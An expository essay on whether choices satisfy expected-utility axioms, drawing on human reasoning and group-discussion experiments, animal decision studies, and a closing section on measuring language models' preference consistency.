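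With 237 participants and four axioms, Herweg and colleagues had 948 cases to classify. In 59% of them, the participant never broke the axiom. Another 25% were violations they could clearly classify, about 70% of them as intentional and 30% as mistakes. They counted a violation as intentional if the participant kept breaking the axiom and, at the end, didn't want it used to make her choices. This definition is rather generous, because it includes someone who preferred to make her own choices from the start and then clicked through the revision screens without changing anything. Nielsen and Rehbeck had the opposite problem, because they offered revisions only to people who had accepted the axiom, which excluded those most likely to reject it.

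### Can experiments show that people are irrational?

Some defenders of expected utility theory consider tests of its axioms irrelevant. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, traces this reply to Friedman, who thought that we should judge theories by their predictions. A theory with false axioms can still make true predictions, which may be enough for an economist who wants to predict prices. But this reply doesn't solve Allais's problem, because every expected-utility maximiser satisfies independence. If someone violates it, the theory has made a false prediction about her choices.

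The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen accepted that people give wrong answers in experiments, but argued in 1981 that this could never show them to be irrational. In his view, we get standards of reasoning by organising ordinary people's considered intuitions about particular cases, much as a linguist works out a grammar from native speakers' judgments. The same intuitions reveal people's underlying competence, so their competence can't fall short of the standards. He concluded that wrong answers must come from slips, lack of education or an experimenter applying the wrong standard.

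The history of decision theory gives Cohen some support. As Pothos and Pleskac recount, seventeenth-century mathematicians thought that a rational person maximises her expected winnings. To follow this rule, she would have to accept some gambles that would almost certainly ruin her if she kept repeating them. People's reluctance to do so helped persuade Bernoulli and later theorists to change the theory, so that a rational person maximises expected utility instead.

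The well-known Linda problem fits Cohen's idea of a slip. People read a description of Linda that suggests a feminist and not a bank teller. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew this, so his competence was not at fault, but Pothos and Pleskac quote him as saying that a little homunculus in his head kept shouting the wrong answer. Independence is a harder case for Cohen, because many people find both the axiom and Allais's choices attractive. Cohen's method is to organise our intuitions, but people who have thought about the conflict still disagree about which to give up.

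In a 2000 paper, Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported that students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, tended to give the standard answer on many reasoning problems. Students who avoided one error also tended to avoid others, a pattern that random slips wouldn't produce. Stanovich and West suggested that it counts in a standard's favour if more able people, or people who have thought harder, move towards it. On a few problems, abler students favoured the non-standard answer, and the researchers suspected that the experimenters' standard was wrong in those cases.

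By this test, independence does poorly in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment. Participants took a cognitive reflection test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. This is only a correlation from one experiment, but it makes it harder to say that people reject independence because they haven't thought about it. Judging the axiom this way also assumes that people who do well on such questions are better judges of standards, an assumption Cohen would presumably want defended.

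Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans argued in 2011 that psychologists should mostly stop judging thought by formal norms. Data about how people think can't establish how they ought to think, and researchers often have several norms to choose from. For example, Pothos and Pleskac describe a card puzzle in which people look for evidence that could confirm a rule rather than refute it. This is a mistake according to classical logic, but Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that it makes sense as an attempt to reduce uncertainty. Elqayam and Evans thought that the search for errors also distracts psychologists from explaining how people actually reason.

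Their advice is good for a psychologist who wants to explain behaviour, but less useful to a pension adviser whose client makes choices like Allais's. The adviser has to decide whether to treat these choices as what the client wants or as a mistake. She could show the client how the choices conflict with independence, explain the best arguments on both sides, and ask her to choose again. If the client revises her choices and remains happy with the revision, it is reasonable to call the originals a mistake by the client's own standards. If the client understands the arguments and keeps her choices, the adviser can call them a mistake only by defending independence, perhaps with Gustafsson's story of the travel agent. The client could still reply that nobody is going to make her those offers.

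## Experiments on people reasoning together

When the pension adviser asks her client to explain a choice, and then objects to the explanation, the two of them are reasoning together. People constantly ask one another for reasons, offer them, object to them, and later hold one another to what they said. Yet psychologists have mostly studied reason-based rationality as if it were a private process. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) point out in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* that nearly all the experiments that made people look like poor deductive reasoners tested them alone.

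### Reasoning as a way to persuade

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, start from a problem in all communication. Listeners gain from what others tell them, but speakers sometimes lie or make mistakes. A listener who believed only people she trusts would miss useful information from everyone else. Arguments help her judge claims from people she doesn't already trust. If a stranger says that a bridge is unsafe, you may ignore him, but if he adds that two of its supports have cracked, you can go and look.

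Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate arguments. In later work they added that people use reasons to justify themselves to others. By reasoning they mean consciously considering the reasons for a conclusion. Someone who looks for her keys in her coat because she remembers putting them there is making an inference, but she isn't reasoning in this sense.

If they are right, people should mostly look for arguments that support their own side, as a lawyer does, and judge other people's arguments more carefully, because accepting a bad one can harm them. A person thinking alone will then tend to collect support for what she already believes, and a discussion with someone who disagrees should help to correct her. McRaney (2022), in *How Minds Change*, describes how Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested this difference by tricking people into judging their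 own arguments as if someone else had written them. More than half of the people who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was bad.

Mercier and Sperber also expect people to favour decisions that are easy to defend, even if they aren't the best ones. This can make their choices inconsistent. Suppose a shopper can't decide between a £200 camera and a better £300 one. The shop then adds a third, which also costs £300 but is worse than the second. She can now justify the second camera as clearly the better of the two at that price, so she buys it. Her choice depends on an option she rejected, which breaks the axiom that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were most willing to change their choices to satisfy. Itamar Simonson reported in 1989 that this effect was stronger when people expected to justify their choices to others, so that expectation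 can make people less rational in the economic sense.

### Wason's four cards

Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the following rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other?

The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break it. Peter Wason introduced this puzzle in 1966. (It is the one for which Oaksford and Chater defended people's usual choices as a sensible way to reduce uncertainty.)

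In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to American undergraduates, some working alone and others in groups of five or six, and the groups did better. Later experiments also found that groups did better, but by a smaller margin. Maciejovsky and Budescu ran one of these experiments (*Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, 2007), and Mercier, Deguchi and colleagues ran another in Japan (*The benefits of argumentation are cross-culturally robust*, 2016). They chose Japan partly because some cultures are said to discourage open debate.

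| Experiment | Correct alone | Correct in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil | 9% | 75% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% |
| Mercier and colleagues, in Japan | 20% | 63% |

A group might succeed just by copying its best member. If 9% of students can solve the task alone, a group of five has a 1 − 0.91⁵ = 38% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of six has a 43% chance. Copying would therefore produce a success rate of about 40%, even if groups always knew whom to copy. Moshman and Geil's groups did far better. The Japanese result is less decisive, because if 20% can solve the task alone, a group of four has a 59% chance of including at least one of them.

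### Separating arguments from confidence

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested the effect of arguments more directly with another puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married.

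In one experiment, participants answered online and then read a single argument against their answer, written by an earlier participant, that gave no sign of the writer's confidence. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds, while none of the 19 who had understood the puzzle did. People who were very sure of the wrong answer were at least as likely to change their minds as people who were less sure. Trouche and colleagues then altered the question so that "cannot be determined" became correct, and showed people the same argument for "yes". It persuaded only 1 of the 26 people with the right answer, so the argument's wording wasn't what had persuaded people before.

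They also had 87 Swiss students solve the puzzle alone and then in groups. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In five groups, one student persuaded the others, who had all agreed on the wrong answer. Three groups found the right answer though no member had started with it. Afterwards, 39% of the students solved two new puzzles alone, including one that looked similar but had the opposite answer. That is an improvement on 22%, but it is below 63%, so some students who accepted their group's answer probably hadn't fully understood it.

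Hearing other people's reasons helps much more than seeing their answers. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, divided 226 French students into 12 large groups. In half the groups, students could discuss a puzzle with their neighbours, and in the other half they could only look at their neighbours' answers. The right answer spread quickly through the groups that talked, even when only 2 students in a group of 14 had it at first. In the silent groups, students improved no faster than they had when working alone. In a further experiment, people passed written arguments along chains of eight. The arguments were as convincing at the end as at the beginning, apparently because people rebuilt them from their own understanding instead of memorising them.

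Savage's and Allais's arguments about Allais's gambles each persuaded many of the people who read them, whereas nearly everyone who changed their answer to the puzzle about Paul and Linda switched to the standard one. If we judge a standard by whether people come to accept it after hearing the arguments, elementary logic does much better than the independence axiom.

### When discussion makes groups worse

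In one of Claidière's discussion groups, nobody had the right answer at the start or at the end. Discussion can also do harm when everyone agrees from the start. Members add arguments for the shared view and nobody challenges them, so the group becomes more extreme. Mercier and Sperber expect this because they think people criticise arguments well only when they have some reason to resist the conclusion.

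Groups also sometimes adopt an answer because the person giving it is confident. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students whether the conclusions of various arguments followed logically. One argument had the premises that no writers are actresses and some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion that some writers aren't famous women. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the premises could still be true if every writer were a famous woman. On two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, people working alone averaged 1.22 correct answers and groups averaged 0.99. Groups did better on valid arguments, including ones with absurd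 conclusions. To show that an argument is invalid, somebody has to think of a counterexample, and people who already believe the conclusion have little reason to look for one. The evidence for the decline is weaker than it looks, because each group gave one joint answer but the analysis counted every member separately. In a second study with 115 students, the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

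Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, analysed that second study further. When only one member had started with the right answer, the group reached it 27% of the time. In a new experiment, 111 students judged arguments about abortion. Groups were again more accurate than individuals (77% versus 67%), but their answers followed the majority's opinion more closely than the opinion of whoever was right.

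Mercier (2025) concludes in *Reasoning and Argumentation* that discussion helps when people share an incentive to get the answer right but disagree about what it is. People seem to underestimate this benefit. Laypeople, managers and psychologists of reasoning all did so when Mercier, Girotto and colleagues (2015) asked them to estimate how well groups do at Wason's task.

### Training people to reason better alone

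If people reason poorly alone because nobody objects, training might teach them to raise the objections themselves. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a single training session with either a computer game or a video. The training covered several biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 31% immediately and at least 23% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 18% at both times. But the participants knew they had been trained to avoid bias, and the tests may have reminded them to be careful.

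Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge removed that reminder in a 2019 experiment with 290 graduate students. As part of their courses, the students decided whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and someone who looks only at the races where the engine failed will miss the effect of cold weather. Because of their timetables, some students had the training before the case and others after it. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose to race. This is good evidence that training can carry over to a different kind of problem, though the students were working on a classroom case, not making a real decision. In a 2021 review, Hans Korteling and colleagues found only twelve adequate studies of whether such training lasts, and only one of whether it transfers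 to different tasks and settings.

None of this training is meant to make people's preferences satisfy the four axioms. A student who learns to ask about the races without engine failures will have better evidence, but her preferences may be no more consistent than before.

### What expected utility can and cannot model

Some arguments fit easily into expected utility theory because they give the listener new information. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that a used car is sound. A sound car would be worth 4 more to her than its price and a faulty one 6 less, so buying it is worth −1 on average. The seller says the car is sound, but he would say so even if it were faulty, so she learns nothing. If he produces an inspection report that only a sound car could have, she buys the car and gains 4. This works even if neither of them is sincere or cares about the other.

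Maciejovsky and Budescu show that some benefits of discussion don't depend on cooperation. They replaced discussion of Wason's task with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting interests. People learned as much as they did in ordinary groups and could apply what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute the learning to feedback from payoffs and pooled information. This kind of learning is fairly easy to model as an exchange between maximisers.

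The puzzle about Paul and Linda is harder to model this way, since everyone already has all the relevant facts. An ideal agent would see the answer at once, so no argument could teach it anything. We need a model of agents with limited computation, for whom checking an answer is easier than finding it. Few people could factorise 82,717 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can check a friend's suggestion that it is 181 × 457.

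In expected-utility theory, an assertion is an act valued by its consequences, so sincerity has no special place. A seller who would lose customers by lying has a reason to be honest, but only while he would lose more than he gained. Ordinary people think a liar has done something wrong even if he profits. *Reasoning as a lie detection device*, a commentary on Mercier and Sperber, proposes that people argue for a more selfish reason, to advertise that they are good at catching lies and errors.

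Accountability also goes beyond the axioms. When Sen's polite guest leaves the largest slice of cake, her choices fit many utility functions, but we can ask her why she left it. If she says she was being polite, we can expect her to take the largest slice when she eats alone, and ask for an explanation if she doesn't. No axiom requires her choices to fit what she said. We could model her as losing some reputation whenever they don't, but that leaves out the idea that she owes anyone an answer. Her explanation is also imperfect evidence of her motive, since people often find reasons for their choices afterwards.

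People sometimes change their goals during an argument. Suppose a conversation persuades a man to stop eating pork. If he already cared about animals and learned how farmers keep pigs, only his beliefs have changed, and expected utility theory describes this well. But he might have known the facts for years and been persuaded that pigs matter. The theory can give him one utility function before the conversation and another after it. It provides no standard for judging whether he was right to change. A modeller could suppose that he already had a deeper goal and was unsure what it required. This may be true of some people, but the assumption is so flexible that it would fit almost any change of mind.

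### Objections, and agents that never argue

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks it later came to support other uniquely human abilities. Mercier and Sperber can accept much of this, since they claim only that argument is the main function of reasoning. They compare reasoning to human feet, which people use for running though they are better shaped for walking.

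Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, raises a serious objection to their evolutionary explanation of one-sided reasoning. The explanation assumes that we benefit from making other people believe whatever we already believe, and Dogramaci argues that this is false. A hunter who wrongly thinks a river is safe to cross gains nothing by persuading his companions to cross it with him. One could reply that the companions can object before crossing, but then the benefit comes from their criticism and not from his success in persuading them. Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *The enduring enigma of reason*, also disputes that the bias is an adaptation, and gives more weight to how social and cultural surroundings shape the way people argue. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because the students have spent their lives answering questions and objections, and their good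 reasoning in groups could come from either evolution or that practice.

On either account, the results depend on facts about people that other agents may not share. An agent that never has to convince anyone gains nothing from a habit of collecting arguments for one side, and discussion can't correct a bias that the agent doesn't have. Discussion also needs disagreement to correct mistakes. Two identical copies of a program with the same evidence may make the same mistake, in which case neither will object to it.

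Mercier cites work by Yilun Du and colleagues (2023) in which discussion between chatbots seemed to improve their answers, much as it improves people's. But chatbots learn from human writing, much of it argument, so their success is weak evidence about an agent that has never encountered anyone else's reasons.

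## Animals and natural selection

As far as anyone knows, animals other than people don't argue about their choices. Researchers can still test whether those choices follow the axioms, because economic rationality depends only on the pattern of an agent's choices. Natural selection also gives a reason to expect animals to follow the axioms well. If inconsistent choices waste food or time, selection should tend to remove them, much as Omohundro expected self-improving machines to remove their own vulnerabilities.

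### Flowers, oatmeal and smells

Some honeybees have circular preferences. Sharoni Shafir let bees choose between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much nectar they held. Bateson (2010) reports in *Rational Choice Behavior* that some individual bees preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, but also preferred D to A.

Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, tested what happens when a third, less attractive option joins two others. If a bee chooses one flower twice as often as another, the constant-ratio rule requires it to keep doing so after the third is added. A weaker rule, regularity, requires only that the new option not increase either old option's share of choices. Both species broke the constant-ratio rule, and the jays also broke regularity. The jays' result is harder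 to explain away. An animal whose ranking simply varied between visits could break the constant-ratio rule but would still satisfy regularity, because a new option could only take choices from the old ones.

Bateson and two colleagues found the same kind of effect in hummingbirds. The birds chose between a flower with 20 microlitres of 40% sugar solution and one with 40 microlitres of 20%, which contain about the same amount of sugar. When the experimenters added a flower with 10 microlitres of 30%, the birds chose the 40% flower more often than before. They may have ranked the flowers by concentration and by volume, without working out how much sugar each contained. The 40% flower ranks first for concentration and second for volume, while the 20% flower ranks first for volume but last for concentration, so a bird using these rankings would favour the 40% flower.

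The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that eats oatmeal and is damaged by bright light. In an experiment published in 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman let slime moulds choose between 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in bright light, and they chose each equally often. When 1% oatmeal in the dark was added as a third option, the slime moulds mostly ignored it but chose the 3% oatmeal about four times as often as the 5%, according to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes this effect in slime moulds that the experimenters had starved.

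A slime mould has no brain with which to compare options. Each part of the cell pulses faster when it touches food and slower in the light, and the whole cell flows towards the parts that pulse faster. Beekman and Latty (2015) explain in *Brainless but Multi-Headed* that they wanted to know whether decoys work only on creatures with neurons. Decoys evidently work on slime moulds too.

Work on the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, suggests one way that adding an option can reverse a preference. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), worms preferred one smell to another by about two to one. When the experimenters added a third smell, which only about 10% of the worms chose, the preference reversed by about the same ratio. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (2019) found that worms usually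 choose consistently, and traced the exceptions to a third smell that interferes with the neurons detecting the preferred one. These worms may value the smells as before but detect one of them less well.

Groups can choose more rationally than their members. Individual ants are susceptible to decoys, but *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011) notes that *Temnothorax* colonies choosing a nest are immune in some situations. By contrast, the board's three directors were each consistent but produced circular preferences by voting.

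### Monkeys and juice

The best evidence of consistency in animals comes from Wolfram Schultz's group at Cambridge, which has tested macaque monkeys on several axioms. In experiments published from 2017, two monkeys chose between bundles of two drinks. The experimenters varied the amounts to find how much of one drink made up for losing some of the other, then drew curves through bundles that a monkey liked equally well. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (2019) reports that the activity of neurons at the front of the monkeys' brains fits these curves.

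In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021) trained four macaques to read on-screen symbols for amounts of juice and the chance of getting them. Each monkey then chose between a medium amount and a gamble between a larger and a smaller amount. All four preferred the medium amount when the chance of the larger amount was low and the gamble when that chance was high, so they were indifferent at some chance in between, as continuity requires.

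The same monkeys' majority choices were transitive in all 141 sets of three amounts, meaning that they never formed a circle. In 125 of the sets (89%), the monkeys also chose the best amount over the worst at least as reliably as they chose the better amount in the closer comparisons.

These were fairly easy tests. A monkey that always takes more juice can't have circular preferences between amounts of juice, whereas Shafir's bees had to trade depth against nectar. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (2017) also found no violations of transitivity, in experiments that tested volume and probability separately. The worst outcome in the continuity test was little or no juice, while people's doubts about continuity concern outcomes like death. The experimenters also left out the few low-value pairs that monkeys sometimes declined to choose between, so the results provide little evidence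 about completeness. Still, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) cites analyses of many human and animal datasets that found relatively few violations of transitivity.

The independence axiom was a harder test. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, gave three monkeys a version of Allais's problem with juice as the reward. A monkey first chose between 0.25 millilitres for certain and a gamble on 0, 0.25 or 0.5 millilitres. The experimenters then replaced the chance of 0.25 millilitres that both options shared with an equal chance of nothing, as in Allais's version. Each monkey faced 18 tests like this, and 18 more in which the experimenters multiplied both options' chances of winning by the same fraction.

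The monkeys clearly reversed their preference in 9 of the 108 tests, and 8 of these reversals ran in the opposite direction to Allais's. Smaller changes in how often they chose each option appeared in 50 tests. These changes are violations by themselves only in the tests with a shared outcome, where they appeared in 22 of 54 (41%). In the other tests, the smaller chances of winning also shrink the difference in expected utility, so a monkey that sometimes makes mistakes would choose the better option less reliably without breaking the axiom.

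A model that weights probabilities, as prospect theory does, fitted the monkeys' choices better than expected utility. The monkeys had practised these gambles for months, which Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest may be why outright reversals were rare. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (*Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, 2023) compared how well people and monkeys satisfy independence, and found that the two species made comparable risky choices.

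### Are people less consistent than other animals?

In 2013, Keith Stanovich argued that people are sometimes less rational than other animals because human minds are more complex. A pigeon that cares only about seed has fewer ways to be inconsistent than a person does. People's preferences depend on context, as with Sen's polite guest. They also depend on what an act symbolises, so a woman may queue in the rain to vote because of what voting expresses, even though her vote will almost certainly make no difference. People also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish he didn't.

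An experiment with capuchin monkeys gives this some support. In *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* (2014), seven monkeys bought food with tokens, and all of them came to prefer the cheaper of two brands, six of them at least 94% of the time. This shows that they clearly noticed the prices. People often think better of a product because it is expensive, but the four monkeys that finished the experiment didn't show this tendency.

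Zilhão describes a version of the ultimatum game for chimpanzees that also impressed Stanovich. One player proposes how to divide a reward, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Chimpanzees almost always made selfish offers and accepted anything above zero, whereas people often reject low offers as unfair.

Rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game can be consistent. Someone who prefers nothing to £1 out of £10, but prefers £5 to nothing, may be maximising a utility function that includes fairness. So the game shows that people and chimpanzees want different things, not that people are less coherent.

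Zilhão objects that Stanovich's argument also confuses Kacelnik's three meanings of rationality. The argument assumes that natural selection, by making animals biologically rational, will also make them economically rational unless something like human complexity prevents it. Zilhão denies that biological rationality leads so directly to economic rationality, and concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no better than people as rational agents. The slime mould supports this objection, since a decoy can change the mould's choices even though the mould has no symbols and no values about its own preferences. Stanovich may still be right about why people make some mistakes, such as valuing a product for its price.

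### Inconsistent choices that help an animal survive

A small bird needs 10 units of energy to survive a winter night. Just before dusk, it can visit a patch that gives 3 units for certain, or one that is equally likely to give 6 or nothing.

| Reserves before feeding | Chance of surviving with the certain 3 | Chance of surviving with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% |

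The bird should take the certain food one evening and the gamble on another. If we record only which patch it visits, it seems to change its mind for no reason, even though both choices maximise its chance of survival.

Differences in hunger could explain some of the decoy effects. Berg and Gigerenzer report that Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio suggested that animals trained with a poor option available get less to eat, so they may choose differently later because they are hungrier. Berg and Gigerenzer also mention a theory that a poor option carries information. If bad food today usually means that food will be scarce tomorrow, an animal that finds bad food has a good reason to choose differently.

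Such explanations can be too flexible. The bird in the example takes more risks when its reserves are low, but gray jays became more willing to risk danger for food when experimenters added to their food stores. Nevai and colleagues (2007) built a model to explain why that could be adaptive. Either pattern can make sense in the right conditions, so researchers need to measure an animal's reserves and predict the direction of the effect before they see its choices.

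An animal's prospects matter too. Kacelnik and his colleagues pointed to animals that visit poorer food sources to check whether they have changed. Suppose one patch gives 5 units a visit and another gave 3 the last time the animal looked, but there is a 10% chance that the second has since improved to 9. Nine times in ten, checking costs 2 units. The tenth time, the animal gains 4 units at once and 4 more on each of its n remaining visits. Checking is therefore worth

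0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 4n = 0.4n − 1.4

on average, which is positive if at least four visits remain. AIXI explores for the same reason.

Prospects can even make the best choices circular. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in 2007 that animals can violate transitivity while maximising their fitness. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that this can happen to an animal that maximises its rate of food gain, because food may disappear or reappear. As BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains, the animal has to decide whether to spend time on a poorer food that is available now when a better one might turn up in a moment. A simplified case needs only food that disappears:

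| Food | Energy | Time to eat it | Disappears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 5 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Grub | 5 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Worm | 6 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

If a bird finds a beetle and a grub, it should eat the beetle first, because the grub will still be there afterwards. That gives it 10 units, while starting with the grub gives it only 5. If it finds a grub and a worm, it should start with the grub and get 11 units instead of 6. But if it finds a beetle and a worm, it has time for only one of them, so it should take the worm, which gives it 6 units instead of 5. So the bird chooses beetle over grub, grub over worm, and worm over beetle.

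These choices are consistent if we count whole meals instead of first bites. Redescribing outcomes can make any behaviour look consistent, but here we can test the new description. If experimenters let the bird take only one item from each pair, its choices should no longer be circular. They might still be circular if the bird follows a rule of thumb that evolved where food often disappears. In that case its choices in the laboratory would be economically irrational, even though the rule is biologically rational.

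Consistent choices can also harm an animal. Berg and Gigerenzer cite an example from Kacelnik and his colleagues in which female ruffs, a kind of wading bird, are worse off when they follow the constant-ratio rule.

### When selection favours expected utility

In 1996 the economist Arthur Robson concluded that whether natural selection produces expected-utility maximisers depends on whether animals' risks are independent or shared. Suppose some insects breed once and then die. Cautious ones always leave 3 offspring, while bold ones are equally likely to leave 7 or 1, an average of 4. If each insect's outcome is independent of the others', a large bold population grows about fourfold every generation and overtakes the cautious one. Selection then favours whichever type has more offspring on average, which amounts to maximising expected utility with the number of offspring as the utility.

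Suppose instead that the weather determines the result for every bold insect at once. Over one good year and one bad year, the bold population multiplies by 7 × 1 = 7 and the cautious one by 3 × 3 = 9, so the cautious population grows faster in the long run. A single insect faces the same odds in both situations, yet selection favours taking the gamble when luck is individual and refusing it when luck is shared. No utility function that depends only on an insect's own number of offspring fits both choices.

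Even where selection favours maximising something, it isn't obvious that the goal belongs to the organism. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha argues that we may treat an organism as an agent with goals if its evolved traits have unity of purpose, meaning that they all contribute to one overall goal. A hawk's eyes, wings and talons all help it to catch prey, and so to survive and breed. Unity of purpose breaks down when parts of an organism evolve at the expense of the rest. For example, some male mice carry a stretch of DNA that spreads because most of their offspring inherit it, even though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. If most of an animal's traits had evolved like this, it would have no single goal.

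Okasha's condition helps us decide which goal to attribute to an organism, because the organism's evolutionary history can give us a reason to attribute one goal rather than another. We couldn't solve this problem for an arbitrary agent. But an organism can meet the condition without choosing consistently. The slime mould's pulsing and flowing may all serve its survival, yet a decoy still affects its choices.

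What increases an animal's fitness is also hard to check in practice. Bateson explains that biologists usually assume that animals maximise fitness in the long run and test which short-term measure best predicts their choices, such as energy gained per minute or, for a bee carrying nectar, energy gained per unit of energy spent. Zilhão relays Kacelnik's warning that this reasoning can become circular if researchers see which strategy an animal prefers and then treat it as the one that maximises fitness.

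### Consistency without reasons

An animal needs very little intelligence to choose transitively. If each flower triggers an approach response of a fixed strength in a bee, and the bee goes to the flower that triggers the strongest response, its choices will be transitive even if it doesn't understand why nectar matters.

Psychologists have looked for reasoning more directly with a task called transitive inference. They reward an animal for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then offer it B and D together for the first time. Most animals choose B, as if they had worked out the order. They earned rewards from B and D equally often during training, so they can't be choosing the one that was rewarded more. But B had appeared alongside A, which was always rewarded, and D alongside E, which never was, so the animals may have come to value B more by association. Bateson concludes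 that there is little evidence of reasoning in animals that a simpler mechanism couldn't explain. This is a strict standard, and Melis and Monsó, who credit their gazelle with responding to evidence at the waterhole, would presumably accept weaker evidence.

Studying the brain can show whether utilities are more than a convenient description. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* reports that neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and reward, code values in a way that fits the continuity axiom. Monkeys may therefore have something like utilities in their brains, which Friedman never assumed of his billiard player. But having neurons that track the value of juice doesn't give a monkey a view about whether it should want juice.

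The monkeys also violated the independence axiom. A person who does so can explain that she would regret giving up a certain fortune, but we have no sign that monkeys think this way. Since monkeys and people make comparable risky choices, some human violations may come from a shared way of weighing probabilities, and people may only explain them by regret afterwards. The reasoning can't always come afterwards, though, because reading Allais's argument led some people to change their choices.

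## Tests of language models' choices

A language model can read a description of two options and choose one straight away, whereas a macaque needs long practice before it can choose between gambles on a screen. The model can also answer thousands of these questions, so researchers can test it on far more choices than any person or animal would make. Its answers often fit a single utility ranking, but that ranking poorly predicts some of the model's other behaviour.

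### From forced choices to a utility ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested language models' preferences among 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two events at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly, with the events in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each event.

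They then fitted utilities to these frequencies. In their statistical model, the utility of an event x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The chance that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, and larger differences into probabilities closer to 1. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1, a parrot 0.4 and a horse −0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the kayak over the parrot 73% of the time, and the parrot over the horse equally often. Even if nobody has asked it about the kayak and the horse, we can predict that it will choose the kayak 88% of the time. Researchers check such predictions against choices they left out of the fit. If the model's preferences often ran in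 circles, no set of averages could predict them well.

Forced choices can't reveal a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that always picks the same option may just be following an arbitrary habit. When a model's answers are evenly split, it would be more informative to add a dollar to one option, as in Thornley's example, and ask again.

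### Consistency in larger models

Early tests were fairly easy. As Andrews reports, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in settings involving risk, time, food and other people's welfare. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four settings, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But it faced relatively few budgets, and choices between only two goods can be inconsistent in fewer ways.

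Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on a much wider range of choices. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three events. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models' choices also fitted a utility function better, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. This held even when a model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by the model's estimates of their chances. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

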